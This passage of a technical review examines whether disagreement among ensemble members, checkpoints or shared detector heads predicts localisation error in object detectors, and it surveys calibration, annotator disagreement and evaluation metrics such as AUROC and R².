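For example, suppose half of all trained models place a 10-pixel box 2 pixels to the left of some point, and the other half place it 2 pixels to the right. Two randomly chosen models give the same box half the time and boxes with an IoU of 0.43 the other half, so the average IoU between models is 0.71. If the true box is equally likely to be in either place, the models' average IoU with it is also 0.71. If the true box is always 5 pixels to the right of the point, their average IoU with it drops to 0.36, but the average IoU between models is still 0.71.

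In terms of squared distance, the condition is easy to check against the earlier split. Two independent members differ by twice the variance on average, while a member and an annotation differ by variance plus squared bias plus label noise. The two are equal when

variance = squared bias + label noise

For the hidden edge, the variance is 4 and the rest of the mean squared error is 25. Ensemble members differ from each other by about 2.8 pixels and from the annotation by about 5.4, so estimating accuracy from their agreement would make the detector look almost twice as accurate as it is.

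In image classification, where a network gives each image one label, something close to this equality holds. If two networks each mislabel a share ε of the test images, they could disagree on any share from 0 to 2ε. Nakkiran and Bansal observed in 2020 that the share is close to ε when the networks learn from separate training sets. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that it stays close even when both networks learn from the same images and differ only in their random starts or in the order of the images. On three standard sets of small images, the test error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement when the networks shared training data, and between 0.9 and 1 times when they did not. Sharing the training data thus made the networks disagree somewhat less often than they erred, as one would expect if they also shared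 some errors.

They also tested networks trained on one style of image and tested on another, using photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. For networks pre-trained on a large image collection, the equality held roughly for most combinations of training and test style. It failed for networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and for those trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

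Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues proved that disagreement equals test error, on average over training runs, if the ensemble is calibrated. Calibration here means, for example, that among all cases where 70% of training runs give an image a certain label, that label is right 70% of the time. This restates the condition above, since the true label then behaves, on average, like the output of one more run. They observed that their own networks nearly met this condition, but did not prove that trained networks do so in general.

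Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that this assumes most of what it is meant to show. They argue that the agreement rate is the accuracy the ensemble would have if the true labels followed its own predictions, so it can differ from the actual accuracy. In their two-class example, class A is correct 70% of the time, but the model gives it a probability of only 20%. Two predictions drawn from this model agree with probability 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68, while a single prediction is correct with probability 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38.

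Checking whether an ensemble is calibrated on new images requires labeling some of them, which the method was meant to avoid. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper. Kirsch and Gal found that deep ensembles are less well calibrated the more their members disagree, even on images like those in training, so the estimate is least reliable on the images where it is most needed. Calibration measured on old images therefore may not carry over to new ones.

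I think the objection shows that the theorem can't guarantee the equality but doesn't undermine the measurements, in which classifiers do come close to it on familiar images.

The condition is harder to meet for boxes, because on each of the four sides, the annotated edge would have to fall within the spread of the ensemble's predicted edges as often as another member's edge does.

### Where an object is and whether it exists

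Spread measures doubt about where an object's edges are, and only among the members that returned a box. Doubt about whether the object exists shows up in how many members found it and in their confidence scores. An object can have a lot of one kind of doubt and little of the other. The five boxes for the person behind the door may be in five different places even when there is no doubt that someone is standing there.

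Work on segmentation provides evidence that uncertainty estimates mostly reflect doubt about location. In segmentation, an uncertainty map gives a value to every pixel, or to every voxel in a 3D scan. In a master's thesis, Reitani (2026) compared these maps with the locations of segmentation errors. When a 2-millimetre band around the boundary was excluded, the share of errors that standard maps found fell by up to 37%, so much of their apparent success came from the boundary.

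*IMPACT-Seg* (2026), which segments anatomical structures in medical scans, ranks structures by how much models from different cross-validation folds disagree about them. It counts a structure as a failure if its Dice score, twice the volume shared with the ground truth divided by the sum of the two volumes, is below 0.7. With the three-dimensional network, a reviewer who checked the most uncertain 10% of structures would catch 58% of the failures, and one who checked 30% would catch 88%. The remaining 398 of the 3,394 failures included every structure that the network had not predicted at all. Those structures never enter the ranking because they have no predicted region in which to measure disagreement.

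A detector has the same gap, which is more serious for some uses. In *Do Object Detection Localization Errors Affect Human Performance and Trust?*, De Witte, Strafforello and van Gemert (2024) asked people to count sea creatures in 30 aquarium images, with about 36 participants for each version of the boxes. The researchers made the errors by hand from the ground-truth boxes to control each kind of error separately.

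| Boxes shown | Mean counting error | Mean time per image (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 18.6 |
| Correct | 1.5 | 17.0 |
| Shifted to an IoU of 0.5 | 1.3 | 29.7 |
| Twice as many boxes, half of them false | 2.5 | 21.9 |
| Half of the boxes missing | 2.2 | 17.9 |

Shifted boxes made people much slower but no less accurate, and did not significantly affect their trust in the system. False and missing boxes significantly raised the counting error. Box position matters less for counting than it would for a robot gripper, because a poorly placed box still adds one to the total. In a counting aid, an alarm based on the spread between boxes would therefore mostly flag errors that don't affect the count.

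### What counts as a real error

Even for location alone, IoU doesn't always measure the error that matters to the person looking at the box. In *Humans Disagree with the IoU for Measuring Object Detector Localization Error* (2022), Strafforello, Rajasekar and colleagues showed pairs of boxes to more than 70 people. Both boxes in a pair had the same IoU, but one was too small and the other too large. For example, if an object is a square 10 pixels wide, centred square boxes 7.1 and 14.1 pixels wide both have an IoU of 0.5. At IoU values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, participants preferred the larger box, regardless of object size. At 0.9 they mostly had no preference. When boxes were shifted instead of resized, participants preferred them on the front of objects that have a front and a back.

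The participants were colleagues and acquaintances of the research team, so the exact percentages may not generalise, but the preference for large boxes was consistent. It also makes sense, because a box that is too large still contains the whole object. Pairwise IoU, like localisation error, doesn't distinguish boxes that are too large from boxes that are too small. Disagreement between a detector's boxes could therefore predict IoU well and still be a poor guide to which boxes a user would reject.

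The label-noise term treats the ground truth as one draw from the markings that different annotators might have made, and in some fields those markings differ greatly. Tan, Addison and Li (2026), in *Calibrating Probabilistic Object Detectors with Annotator Disagreement*, collected dentists' markings of disease on X-rays and found an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.109, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

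Because the dentists agree so little, Tan and colleagues compare the detector with the whole set of annotations instead of a single true box. They treat existence and location separately. A dentist who leaves a spot unmarked counts as having labelled it "background", so if three of five mark a lesion, the target is 0.6 for the lesion and 0.4 for background, and a detector that gives the lesion 0.9 is off by 0.3. For location, the detector predicts a range for each edge, and the share of annotators' edges inside it should match the certainty the detector assigns to that range. By this standard, a wide spread can be the correct output. If the dentists disagree about a lesion's outline, a detector that returns five identical boxes is overconfident, even if one dentist drew exactly that box.

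Ordinary uncertainty estimates don't seem to detect disagreement between annotators by themselves. *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) used retinal images that two observers had marked independently. The observers disagreed on only 5.3% of the pixels, and 91.7% of that disagreement lay within two pixels of a boundary. On the disputed pixels, every uncertainty estimate was close to chance at distinguishing the model's errors from its correct predictions. This is unsurprising because whether a prediction there counts as an error depends on which observer's marking is used as the ground truth. But ambiguous labels explain only part of the estimates' weakness near boundaries, since most of it remained when the evaluation covered only pixels on which the observers agreed.

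Researchers sometimes treat agreement between experts as the best score a model could reach. *TriALS* (2026), a benchmark for finding liver lesions in CT scans, uses the Dice score between two radiologists this way, which is 0.742 on scans with contrast dye in the veins and 0.574 on scans without dye. A lesion that only one radiologist marked counts as zero, so these scores combine disagreement about where a lesion's outline is with disagreement about whether the lesion exists. They are also not a strict ceiling, because a model can agree with the experts better than they agree with each other. In the example of the hidden edge, the squared difference between two annotators averages 18 square pixels, twice the label noise, but a model that always predicted the annotators' average position would have an average squared difference of only 9 from each of them.

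An ensemble can reflect annotator disagreement if its members are trained on different annotators' labels. Campi, Tondo and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging*, using images of organoids, small clumps of tissue grown from patients' tumours. Two experts marked the healthy organoids in the same 80 images. One marked about 60 per image and the other about 40, although both had started from the same detector's suggestions. Scoring one expert's boxes against the other's gave an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.63.

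The team trained ten models on each expert's boxes and combined all 20, counting a missing box as a confidence of zero. They compared this ensemble with another of 20 models, each trained on a random mixture of both experts' boxes. On 20 further images that the experts had marked together, the calibration error (D-ECE) was 0.08 for the first ensemble and 0.15 for the second, with similar accuracy. Disagreement between members of the first ensemble included some of the label noise, which an ensemble trained on a single set of labels would miss.

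The test set is small and there were only two experts, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Adding more models did little to reduce the calibration error of either ensemble. Campi and colleagues suspect that the members were too alike because all started from the same pre-trained checkpoint.

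## Are checkpoints from one training run different enough?

Campi and colleagues suspected that a shared pre-trained start had made their models too alike. Checkpoints from a single training run have even more in common, because each is a later version of the one before. But they require no extra training. A network trains by passing over its images many times, and each pass is an epoch. Training software routinely saves copies of the weights along the way, so an engineer who keeps five of these checkpoints has five ensemble members from one run.

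### Collecting members from a single run

The simplest method keeps the checkpoints from the last few epochs. How much they differ depends largely on the learning rate, which scales how far each training step moves the weights. Engineers usually lower the rate during training, so the weights move less and less.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Snapshot Ensembles*, deliberately raised the rate again. They split a run of T steps into M equal cycles. Each cycle starts at a high learning rate α₀, which pushes the network away from the solution it had reached, and falls almost to zero, which lets the network settle into another. With s steps completed in the current cycle, the rate is

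α = (α₀ / 2) × (cos(πs / L) + 1)

where L is the length of a cycle, T/M. The program saves a snapshot at the end of each cycle. A 300-epoch run with six cycles gives six snapshots, 50 epochs apart.

Weight averaging also starts from several checkpoints, but it averages their weights into one network. That network returns one set of boxes, so there is no disagreement to measure. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) describes SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian), which fits a Gaussian distribution to the weights that the network passes through late in training. Ten random draws from this distribution give ten networks, with boxes to match and compare as usual.

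Weight averaging is more likely to work when the checkpoints have settled in the same region of weight space. If a run's checkpoints average well, their predictions may therefore differ too little to give a useful measure of uncertainty.

### Why checkpoints tend to share errors

Researchers often explain the difference between checkpoints and separately trained networks using the loss landscape, a map where each point is a possible setting of the weights and the height is the network's training error. Training moves downhill from a starting point into a valley, or basin. Fort and colleagues argued in 2019 that networks from different random starts end in different basins with high ground between them, and that this is why deep ensembles work so well. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, they supported this by measuring how similar the networks' predictions were. Dropout and SWAG, in contrast,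 explore the area around a single solution.

Two checkpoints from one run share their starting weights and all training up to the earlier checkpoint. If the network predicts boxes that are too short for a certain type of truck at epoch 280, it will probably still do so at epoch 290. Members of a deep ensemble usually learn from the same images too, but each is trained separately.

It is less clear whether a rising learning rate moves the network into a new basin. Gillis and Trappenberg write that snapshots typically stay in one, but they infer their rating of the method's uncertainty from its structure, not from direct benchmarks. Huang and colleagues tested the question by mixing the weights of two snapshots, θ₁ and θ₂:

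θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

"Snapshot Ensembles" interpolates between the weights of each snapshot and those of the final network, moving the mixing coefficient λ from 0 to 1 and measuring test error at each point. A spike in error along the way indicates that the two networks lie in different basins. Most snapshots from the cyclic learning-rate schedule did not appear to lie in the same basin as the final network. With an ordinary schedule, the two snapshots before the final one did, and the outputs of the last three were highly correlated.

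A spike in loss on the straight line between two networks doesn't rule out a curved, low-loss path between them, and it is little evidence of how differently they predict. The ensemble's accuracy is a more practical measure. Huang and colleagues' snapshot ensemble did about as well as an ensemble of two networks trained separately for the full 300 epochs. That is a gain from a single training run, but it suggests that six snapshots are worth far fewer than six independently trained networks.

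### What tests on classifiers found

Most of the evidence comes from classification, where there are no boxes. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Huang and colleagues' largest network had an error rate of 19.25% alone. An ensemble of checkpoints spaced evenly through an ordinary run did no better, at 19.30%, while an ensemble of cyclic snapshots reached 17.41%. A third ensemble, whose members each started from new random weights but got only a sixth of the training, reached 18.38%. For a large network on a fixed training budget, longer training therefore reduced error more than independent starts did.

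Better accuracy doesn't guarantee better uncertainty. In *Fast and Reliable Uncertainty Quantification with Neural Network Ensembles*, Thuy and Benoit (2024) trained classifiers on synthetic images of five industrial parts and tested them on those parts and ten unseen ones. An ensemble of eight snapshots correctly classified 97.2% of the images of familiar parts, compared with 97.7% for a single network and 98.5% for an ensemble of eight separate networks.

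On the unseen parts, where members should disagree, most snapshots still agreed closely and only a few early ones differed much from the rest. The ensemble's uncertainty did rise, but mainly because individual members predicted labels with lower confidence. This matters for detectors because most of them give no uncertainty estimate for the box itself, so box uncertainty can only be measured from differences between members.

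The networks in that study had only about 81,000 weights and took greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels, so the results may not carry over to larger networks. Among the methods that use fewer resources than a deep ensemble, BatchEnsemble did best and matched the deep ensemble. Its members share one set of weights, which each member rescales slightly. But *LoRA-Ensemble* (Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues, 2024) applied BatchEnsemble to a much larger vision transformer on CIFAR-100 and found it less accurate than a single network (68.8% against 76.6%). Gillis and Trappenberg also cite a 2026 finding that BatchEnsemble's members make nearly identical predictions.

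Mühlematter and colleagues also tested snapshots, with 16 members per ensemble. Their second dataset consists of skin-lesion photographs. Lower calibration error is better.

| Model | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 calibration error | Skin-lesion accuracy (%) | Skin-lesion calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 76.6 | 0.145 | 84.1 | 0.139 |
| 16 snapshots | 77.0 | 0.123 | 84.9 | 0.058 |
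| 16 separately trained networks | 79.8 | 0.100 | 85.8 | 0.105 |

The snapshots were less accurate than the separately trained networks on both datasets, but much better calibrated on the skin lesions. Calibration also depends on how overconfident each member is, so this doesn't mean that the snapshots disagreed more. The cycles were very short, at one epoch on CIFAR-100 and three on the skin lesions, which may have put the snapshots at a disadvantage. The separately trained networks were also at a disadvantage, because all 16 started from the same pre-trained weights. Detectors often start that way too, so this comparison may be more realistic than one with fully independent networks.

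The most favourable evidence for plain checkpoints comes from Chitta, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Training Data Subset Search with Ensemble Active Learning*. They trained classifiers on 40% of ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and saved a checkpoint after each of the last 20 epochs. On the other 768,000 images, any two consecutive checkpoints gave the same label only about 58% of the time. All 20 agreed on 11.7% of the images, although each was right on more than 70%. An ensemble of five checkpoints was right on 81.5% of these images, compared with 82.6% for five separately trained networks and 70.9% for one network.

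That is a lot of disagreement for neighbouring checkpoints. If two networks are each right 71% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on about 50% of the images, so 58% agreement is not far above what unrelated errors would produce. The images were also comparatively easy, because the team had already moved those that caused the most disagreement into the training set. The contrast with Huang and colleagues' highly correlated late snapshots is hard to explain. The random crops and flips that Chitta and colleagues used in training may still have been active when the checkpoints made their predictions. If so, some of the disagreement came from the altered images and not from the weights.

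The team also used the disagreement within each ensemble to choose more images for the training set. A new network trained on the enlarged set reached 70.1% accuracy when five checkpoints chose the images, 70.0% when five separate networks chose them, and 69.2% when they were chosen at random. The checkpoints were as good as separate networks at finding useful training images. Mistakes matter less in this task than in judging a single prediction, because a few poor choices among half a million images do little harm.

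### Weak early checkpoints and frozen late ones

Disagreement between checkpoints can overstate or understate the final detector's error. An early checkpoint may disagree with the others only because it is worse. Suppose the final checkpoint places the edge of a box 1 pixel too far right and an early one places it 9 pixels too far right. The variance is 16 square pixels, which suggests high uncertainty even though the final detector is almost correct. Averaging the two predictions increases the final detector's error from 1 pixel to 5.

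This probably explains part of the diversity in Thuy and Benoit's snapshots, where the early members differed most. Huang and colleagues likewise found that the first three snapshots from their ordinary schedule had much higher error than the final network. Using more cycles makes this worse because each member gets less training. On ImageNet, with 90 epochs in total, two cycles gave 23.3% error, but three gave 24.0%, about the same as a single network.

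Disagreement from early checkpoints may still be useful, because an object that the detector learned to locate only late in training may be hard, and its box may still be less reliable than others. But the spread then mixes the detector's current uncertainty with its training history. Reporting each member's mAP next to the disagreement would at least show whether the members are of similar quality.

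Late checkpoints can instead be too similar. If the learning rate follows a single cosine decay over 300 epochs, it is already below 0.1% of its starting value five epochs before the end. The last five checkpoints are then nearly the same network, so their boxes will almost coincide whether they are right or wrong. An engineer could easily mistake this agreement for certainty.

The learning-rate schedule doesn't fully explain how much checkpoints differ. Chitta and colleagues kept the rate constant over their last 20 epochs, which may have helped their checkpoints keep changing. But Huang and colleagues' ordinary schedule also ended on a constant rate, and its late snapshots were highly correlated. Raising the rate again makes the snapshots more varied but may make the final model worse. In about half of Huang and colleagues' comparisons, the last snapshot of a cyclic run was no better on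 its own than a network trained in the ordinary way.

### Detectors whose members share parts

Checkpoint ensembles save training time but still need a full pass through the network for every member. Another approach runs the compute-heavy part of the detector once and duplicates only the later layers.

Akola and Franchi built a Faster R-CNN with one proposal network and three separately trained second stages, or heads. They compared it with an ensemble of three full detectors on three datasets, merging the boxes with weighted boxes fusion in both cases.

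| Dataset | Evaluation time saved | Average precision, full → shared | Calibration error, full → shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOT16 (pedestrians) | 38% | 0.773 → 0.770 | 0.121 → 0.124 |
| KITTI (driving) | 37% | 0.552 → 0.547 | 0.178 → 0.190 |
| BDD100K (driving) | 35% | 0.219 → 0.215 | 0.105 → 0.123 |

Sharing reduced accuracy only slightly, but calibration worsened on all three datasets, most clearly on BDD100K. Sharing can also cause missed detections that calibration error doesn't capture. All three heads refine the same proposals, so if the proposal network finds nothing near a half-hidden person, no head can return a box there. Three full detectors would have three chances to find that person.

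Sharing can also make the heads themselves too similar. Qutub, Kose and colleagues (2023), in *BEA*, duplicated the output layers of YOLOv3, a one-stage detector, to make what they call a Budding Ensemble Architecture. With the usual training objective, the two copies confidently agreed on correct and incorrect predictions alike. The team therefore added two terms to the objective. For any output φ, such as a box's width or its confidence score, let φ₁ and φ₂ be the values from the two copies. The added penalties are

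2 / |φ₁ − φ₂| where there is no object

|φ₁ − φ₂| / 2 where there is an object

Training minimizes both penalties, so the copies' predictions differ more on background and less on objects. On KITTI, this reduced the uncertainty error, the measure from Miller and colleagues' comparison of grouping methods, to 4.6%, compared with 12.0% for a single YOLOv3 and 9.0% for an ensemble of five. The mAP was 54.8, almost the same as the five-member ensemble's 55.1.

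However, this test measured uncertainty as one minus the confidence score, not as the difference between boxes. Qutub and colleagues did include box differences in a separate test of whether the detector could recognise images from other datasets. The new design did far better there than the ordinary ensembles, but the researchers scored those ensembles by confidence alone, so the test doesn't show which design's disagreement was more useful.

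The second penalty pulls the two boxes on a real object together, which suppresses differences that might reveal a badly placed edge. Disagreement in this design should help separate objects from background, but it will probably be less useful for separating accurate boxes from loose ones.

Enderich and Heming, in *Real-time capable Ensemble Estimation for 2D Object Detection*, duplicated even less. They gave SSD, another one-stage detector, several classification heads but only one box head. On KITTI, three classification heads raised mAP from 0.58 to 0.66 and increased running time by 18% over the ordinary detector. Five heads raised mAP to 0.71 and increased running time by 40%.

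Nearly all of the improvement with three heads depended on a diversity term in the training objective, which rewards the heads for spreading out around their average, the spread that Krogh and Vedelsby called ambiguity. Without the term, three heads reached an mAP of only 0.59. At ten times the term's best setting, mAP fell back to 0.64. Enderich and Heming varied only the class predictions because they consider wrong classes and missed objects the most serious errors in practice. Their design therefore gives no box disagreement, and they measured accuracy, not the quality of the uncertainty.

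In these detectors, sharing layers meant that extra heads needed little extra computation, but adding heads trained together on the same features helped little until the training objective made them differ. Ensemble members that share some weights can still vary. Mühlematter and colleagues froze a pre-trained transformer and gave each member its own small set of added weights. On the skin lesions, these members disagreed more than the 16 separately trained networks did, and their ensemble was more accurate (88.0% against 85.8%). They tested classification, so it remains open whether the same approach would produce useful variety in boxes.

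### What each option costs

The table shows resource use as a multiple of a single network's. The figures for eight-member ensembles are from Thuy and Benoit, and the inference times for detectors are from Akola and Franchi and from Enderich and Heming. The other figures follow from how each method works.

| Method | Training | Stored weights | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight separate networks | 8 | 8 | 8 |
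| Eight snapshots from one run | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| One network with averaged weights | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SWAG | About 1 | More than 1 | 1 per draw |
| Three full Faster R-CNN detectors | About 3 | 3 | 3.8 to 4.1 |
| Faster R-CNN with shared proposals and three heads | Between 1 and 3 | Between 1 and 3 | 2.4 to 2.7 |
| SSD with three classification heads | Slightly more than 1 | Slightly more than 1 | 1.18 |

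Snapshots save a lot of computation for a team that can't train a large detector eight times, but they don't reduce computation at inference unless the members take turns on successive video frames. A car or robot with a fixed onboard computer may benefit more from shared layers, though this requires changing the network and training it again. Plain checkpoints have the advantage that they often exist already.

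### The missing test on boxes

A brief search found no study that compares disagreement between checkpoints' boxes with true localisation error. Chitta and colleagues applied their method to a driving detector, with 847,000 training images, but they scored disagreement between class probabilities at each location and ignored the box coordinates. Akola and Franchi print the variance of each merged box on example images without checking it against the ground truth. Some medical detectors merge boxes from several epochs, so a search of that literature might find a direct test.

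Classification results can't show whether checkpoints from one run place their boxes differently. Two checkpoints may agree that an object is a truck but put its edges in different places, or they may draw the same box and disagree about the label. A gain in mAP from merging checkpoints doesn't show that their boxes differ either, since it could come from better confidence scores or from objects that only one checkpoint found.

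A direct test would compare five late checkpoints with five separately trained detectors of similar accuracy, using the same labelled images and the same box-matching method. For each group, it would measure how well box disagreement ranks objects by localisation error, comparing only objects of similar size because both quantities tend to be high for small boxes. It should also count the objects that each group misses entirely. The checkpoint half needs no new training, so a team with saved checkpoints and a labelled validation set could run it on its own detector.

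## Does disagreement show which boxes are wrong?

To test whether disagreement shows which boxes are wrong, researchers run the ensemble on labelled images, merge the boxes, and record each merged box's disagreement and localisation error. Disagreement is a useful warning if it tends to be higher in boxes with larger errors, or higher in false positives than in correct boxes. Researchers measure these relationships in several ways, which can lead to different conclusions about the same boxes.

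### Ways to score a warning signal

Rank correlation compares two orderings of the same boxes, one by disagreement and one by localisation error. If dᵢ is the difference between box i's positions in the two orderings, and no boxes tie, Spearman's coefficient for n boxes is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σᵢ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Rank correlation is 1 if two orderings are the same, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Its value depends heavily on which boxes are included. *RiO-DETRv2* (2026) presents a single detector for rotated boxes in aerial images. For each side of a box, the network assigns probabilities to 33 possible positions, and the entropy of these probabilities measures how spread out they are. On 114,229 boxes that matched an object with an IoU of at least 0.5, entropy had a rank correlation of 0.78 with localisation error. The 10% of boxes with the lowest entropy had an average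 error of 0.049, compared with 0.180 for all matched boxes.

The same study also compared confidence scores with quality across all 3.5 million predictions, giving every wrong prediction a quality of zero. The rank correlation was 0.30. Even a perfect ranking would reach only about 0.31, because about 97% of the predictions are wrong and tie at zero.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a signal separates false positives from correct boxes. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen false positive has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct box, so guessing gives 0.5. Easy cases can inflate it. Suppose 90% of the false positives lie on plain background and all rank as more uncertain than every correct box, while the other 10% are hard cases that rank at random. The AUROC is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, although the signal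 does no better than guessing on the hard cases.

AUARC, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, is the average accuracy of the remaining boxes as the evaluator discards the most uncertain ones step by step. With three correct boxes and one wrong one, a perfect uncertainty signal discards the wrong box first, so accuracy is 0.75 for all four boxes and 1 after that, which averages 0.94. A detector whose boxes are 95% correct would score 0.95 even with a random signal, so AUARC isn't a fair way to compare signals from detectors of different accuracy.

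Some researchers instead train a small model to predict each box's IoU from several signals, and report R², the share of the variation in IoU that the model explains. R² measures how much information the signals contain together, but not which signal the information came from. It also depends on the mix of boxes. If the test includes many boxes on plain background, a model can explain much of the variation just by separating them from boxes on real objects, even if it can't predict which boxes on real objects are loose.

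Proper scoring rules test the size of the stated uncertainty as well as its order. For one edge, with predicted position μ, stated variance v and true position y, the logarithmic rule gives a penalty of

½ ln v + (y − μ)² / (2v)

The expected penalty is lowest when v equals the expected squared error. For the hidden edge in the earlier example, the members' variance was 4 square pixels and the expected squared error was 29. The expected penalty is 4.3 when v is 4 and 2.2 when v is 29. But multiplying every variance by the same well-chosen constant can lower the penalty without changing which boxes look most uncertain. A detector can also lower its penalty by placing boxes more accurately, even if its variances are no better at showing which boxes are wrong.

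### Predicting false positives and IoU

Riedlinger, Rottmann and colleagues made the most direct comparison of ensembles with other signals in *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors*. They used YOLOv3 on COCO, KITTI and Pascal VOC, another set of everyday photographs. They collected a set of signals for every box, then trained small decision-tree models to predict from these signals whether the box was a false positive and what its IoU with the ground truth was. They tested the models on images not used to train them.

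The ensemble had five separately trained detectors, and Monte Carlo dropout used 30 passes. MetaDetect, an earlier method, needs only one pass because it measures the spread among the candidate boxes that NMS would discard. The gradient method treats a predicted box as the ground truth and computes how much a training step on it would change the network's weights. A large change suggests the prediction is uncertain.

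| Signals | AUROC: VOC / COCO / KITTI (%) | R² for IoU: VOC / COCO / KITTI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 90.7 / 83.0 / 96.5 | 48.3 / 32.6 / 78.9 |
| All class probabilities | 93.8 / 82.9 / 97.1 | 53.9 / 37.0 / 78.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96.7 / 89.0 / 97.6 | 61.6 / 43.9 / 82.1 |
| Five-member ensemble | 96.9 / 89.0 / 98.0 | 61.5 / 43.5 / 84.2 |
| MetaDetect | 95.8 / 87.2 / 98.2 | 60.4 / 44.2 / 85.9 |
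| Gradients | 95.8 / 88.1 / 98.0 | 62.5 / 44.9 / 85.4 |
| Dropout, ensemble and MetaDetect | 97.7 / 91.1 / 98.6 | 69.4 / 54.1 / 87.8 |
| The same three with gradients | 98.0 / 91.7 / 98.7 | 72.3 / 56.1 / 88.8 |

The ensemble beat the confidence score on all three datasets, by the widest margins on VOC and COCO. This is good evidence that an ensemble's outputs contain information about error that the score lacks. But the experiment doesn't isolate the spread of the boxes. The dropout and ensemble signals are computed from everything a detector outputs, including confidence scores and class probabilities, so the gain may come partly or mostly from disagreement about what the object is.

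The size of the gain also depends on the measure. On COCO, the ensemble raised AUROC for separating correct from false boxes by 6 points, but it raised average precision on the same task by less than 2 points, from 62.3 to 64.1. MetaDetect had a lower AUROC than the ensemble but a higher average precision, at 69.4.

With a single network, MetaDetect achieved an R² within about 2 points of the ensemble's on every dataset, and higher on COCO and KITTI. The discarded candidates seem to contain about as much information about IoU as four extra detectors. Combining the two signals still helped, so they overlap only partly. On KITTI, the plain detector processed 43 images per second, while the ensemble, running its members one after another, processed only 9.

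The R² of 78.9% for the confidence score on KITTI is consistent with the weak link between confidence and IoU that Jiang, Luo and colleagues found among boxes already on an object. Riedlinger and colleagues kept around 150 boxes per image, most of which can't have been on separate objects, and a score can explain a lot of the variation in IoU by being low for those boxes.

### Does disagreement add anything to the confidence score?

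Every detector already outputs a confidence score, so disagreement is worth computing only if it improves on that score. Roza and colleagues compared the two in *Assessing Box Merging Strategies and Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Multimodel Object Detection* and concluded that estimated variances predicted detection quality better. *Uncertainty Estimation in Object Detection*, Fraunhofer's account of its own work, describes an experiment on KITTI with EfficientDet-D0, a small one-stage detector. High variance was a more consistent sign of low IoU than low confidence was. Outside the group of well-placed, high-confidence boxes, confidence was spread almost evenly regardless of IoU.

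However, each network learned to output those variances along with its boxes, using a changed training objective, so they didn't measure disagreement between ensemble members. The confidence scores also came from ordinary detectors and the variances from the retrained ones, so the comparison was between different models. The result supports the idea that box uncertainty differs from confidence, but it doesn't show that an ensemble's spread would do as well as a learned variance.

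Other signals can add less to the confidence score when the detector is stronger. Riedlinger and colleagues repeated part of their comparison with Cascade R-CNN, a much more accurate detector. On COCO, its confidence score alone identified false positives with an AUROC of 94.1%, the same as MetaDetect. MetaDetect still predicted IoU slightly better, with an R² of 58.7% against 56.3%. They didn't report results for an ensemble of this detector.

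The least favourable result for ensembles comes from netidee's *Benchmarking framerate of uncertainty estimation methods for object detection* (2025). The project trained YOLO11n, a very small detector, on clear-weather driving images and tested it on images with fog, rain or other changes. It ranked boxes by one minus confidence, disagreement between duplicated parts of the network, dropout, and an uncertainty that the network learned to predict. Plain confidence did best on all four uncertainty measures. The duplicated parts and dropout did clearly worse and were slower.

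Confidence and disagreement may be good at detecting different kinds of error, which would help reconcile these results. The confidence score is trained to separate objects from background, so it has an advantage on at least two of netidee's four measures, which test that separation. Riedlinger and colleagues also used a trained model to combine many signals, whereas netidee used each signal by itself. Disagreement can improve such a combination even if it performs worse than confidence on its own.

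Even when combined signals rank boxes better, the detector may not improve much. Riedlinger and colleagues replaced the confidence score with their model's estimate and recomputed mAP. With dropout signals, mAP stayed about the same despite the higher AUROC. The other combinations raised mAP by 1 to 2 points.

Disagreement probably adds most for boxes that are on a real object but badly placed, where confidence is a weak signal of error, but this case is also the least tested. The box stability score, which compares a detector's boxes with and without dropout, showed only a weak correlation for single boxes in the paper that introduced it.

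### Catching errors by flagging more boxes

A deployed system needs a cut-off above which it treats a box as uncertain, and a method can appear to catch many errors simply because its cut-off flags many boxes. In *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared Monte Carlo dropout with their own method, MC-GLM, but did not test an ensemble. MC-GLM makes tiny random changes to a trained detector's weights and measures how far each box moves. They tested both methods with ten samples each on the nuScenes driving dataset, using CenterPoint, a detector that finds three-dimensional boxes in laser scans.

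Boxes with above-average uncertainty counted as uncertain, and each box's IoU determined whether it counted as accurate.

| Measure | Dropout | MC-GLM |
|---|---|---|
| Share of "certain" boxes that are accurate | 92% | 92% |
| Share of inaccurate boxes marked "uncertain" | 9% | 40% |
| Share of all boxes either accurate and certain, or inaccurate and uncertain | 87% | 62% |

MC-GLM seems to catch over four times as many inaccurate boxes as dropout, but it also flags about six times as many boxes. The three figures imply, up to rounding, that MC-GLM flagged about 36% of all boxes and dropout about 6%. Flagging 36% of the boxes at random would catch 36% of the inaccurate ones, so MC-GLM did only a little better than chance at this cut-off. Dropout caught 9% of the inaccurate boxes by flagging 6% of all boxes, which is a better rate, but it still missed 91% of the inaccurate ones. Only about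 8% of all boxes were inaccurate, so a method that called every box certain would also have reached 92% on the first measure.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the cut-off and reported that MC-GLM did better than dropout on the first two measures. Even so, a catch rate is hard to interpret unless the share of flagged boxes is reported with it.

### Why a higher PDQ can mislead

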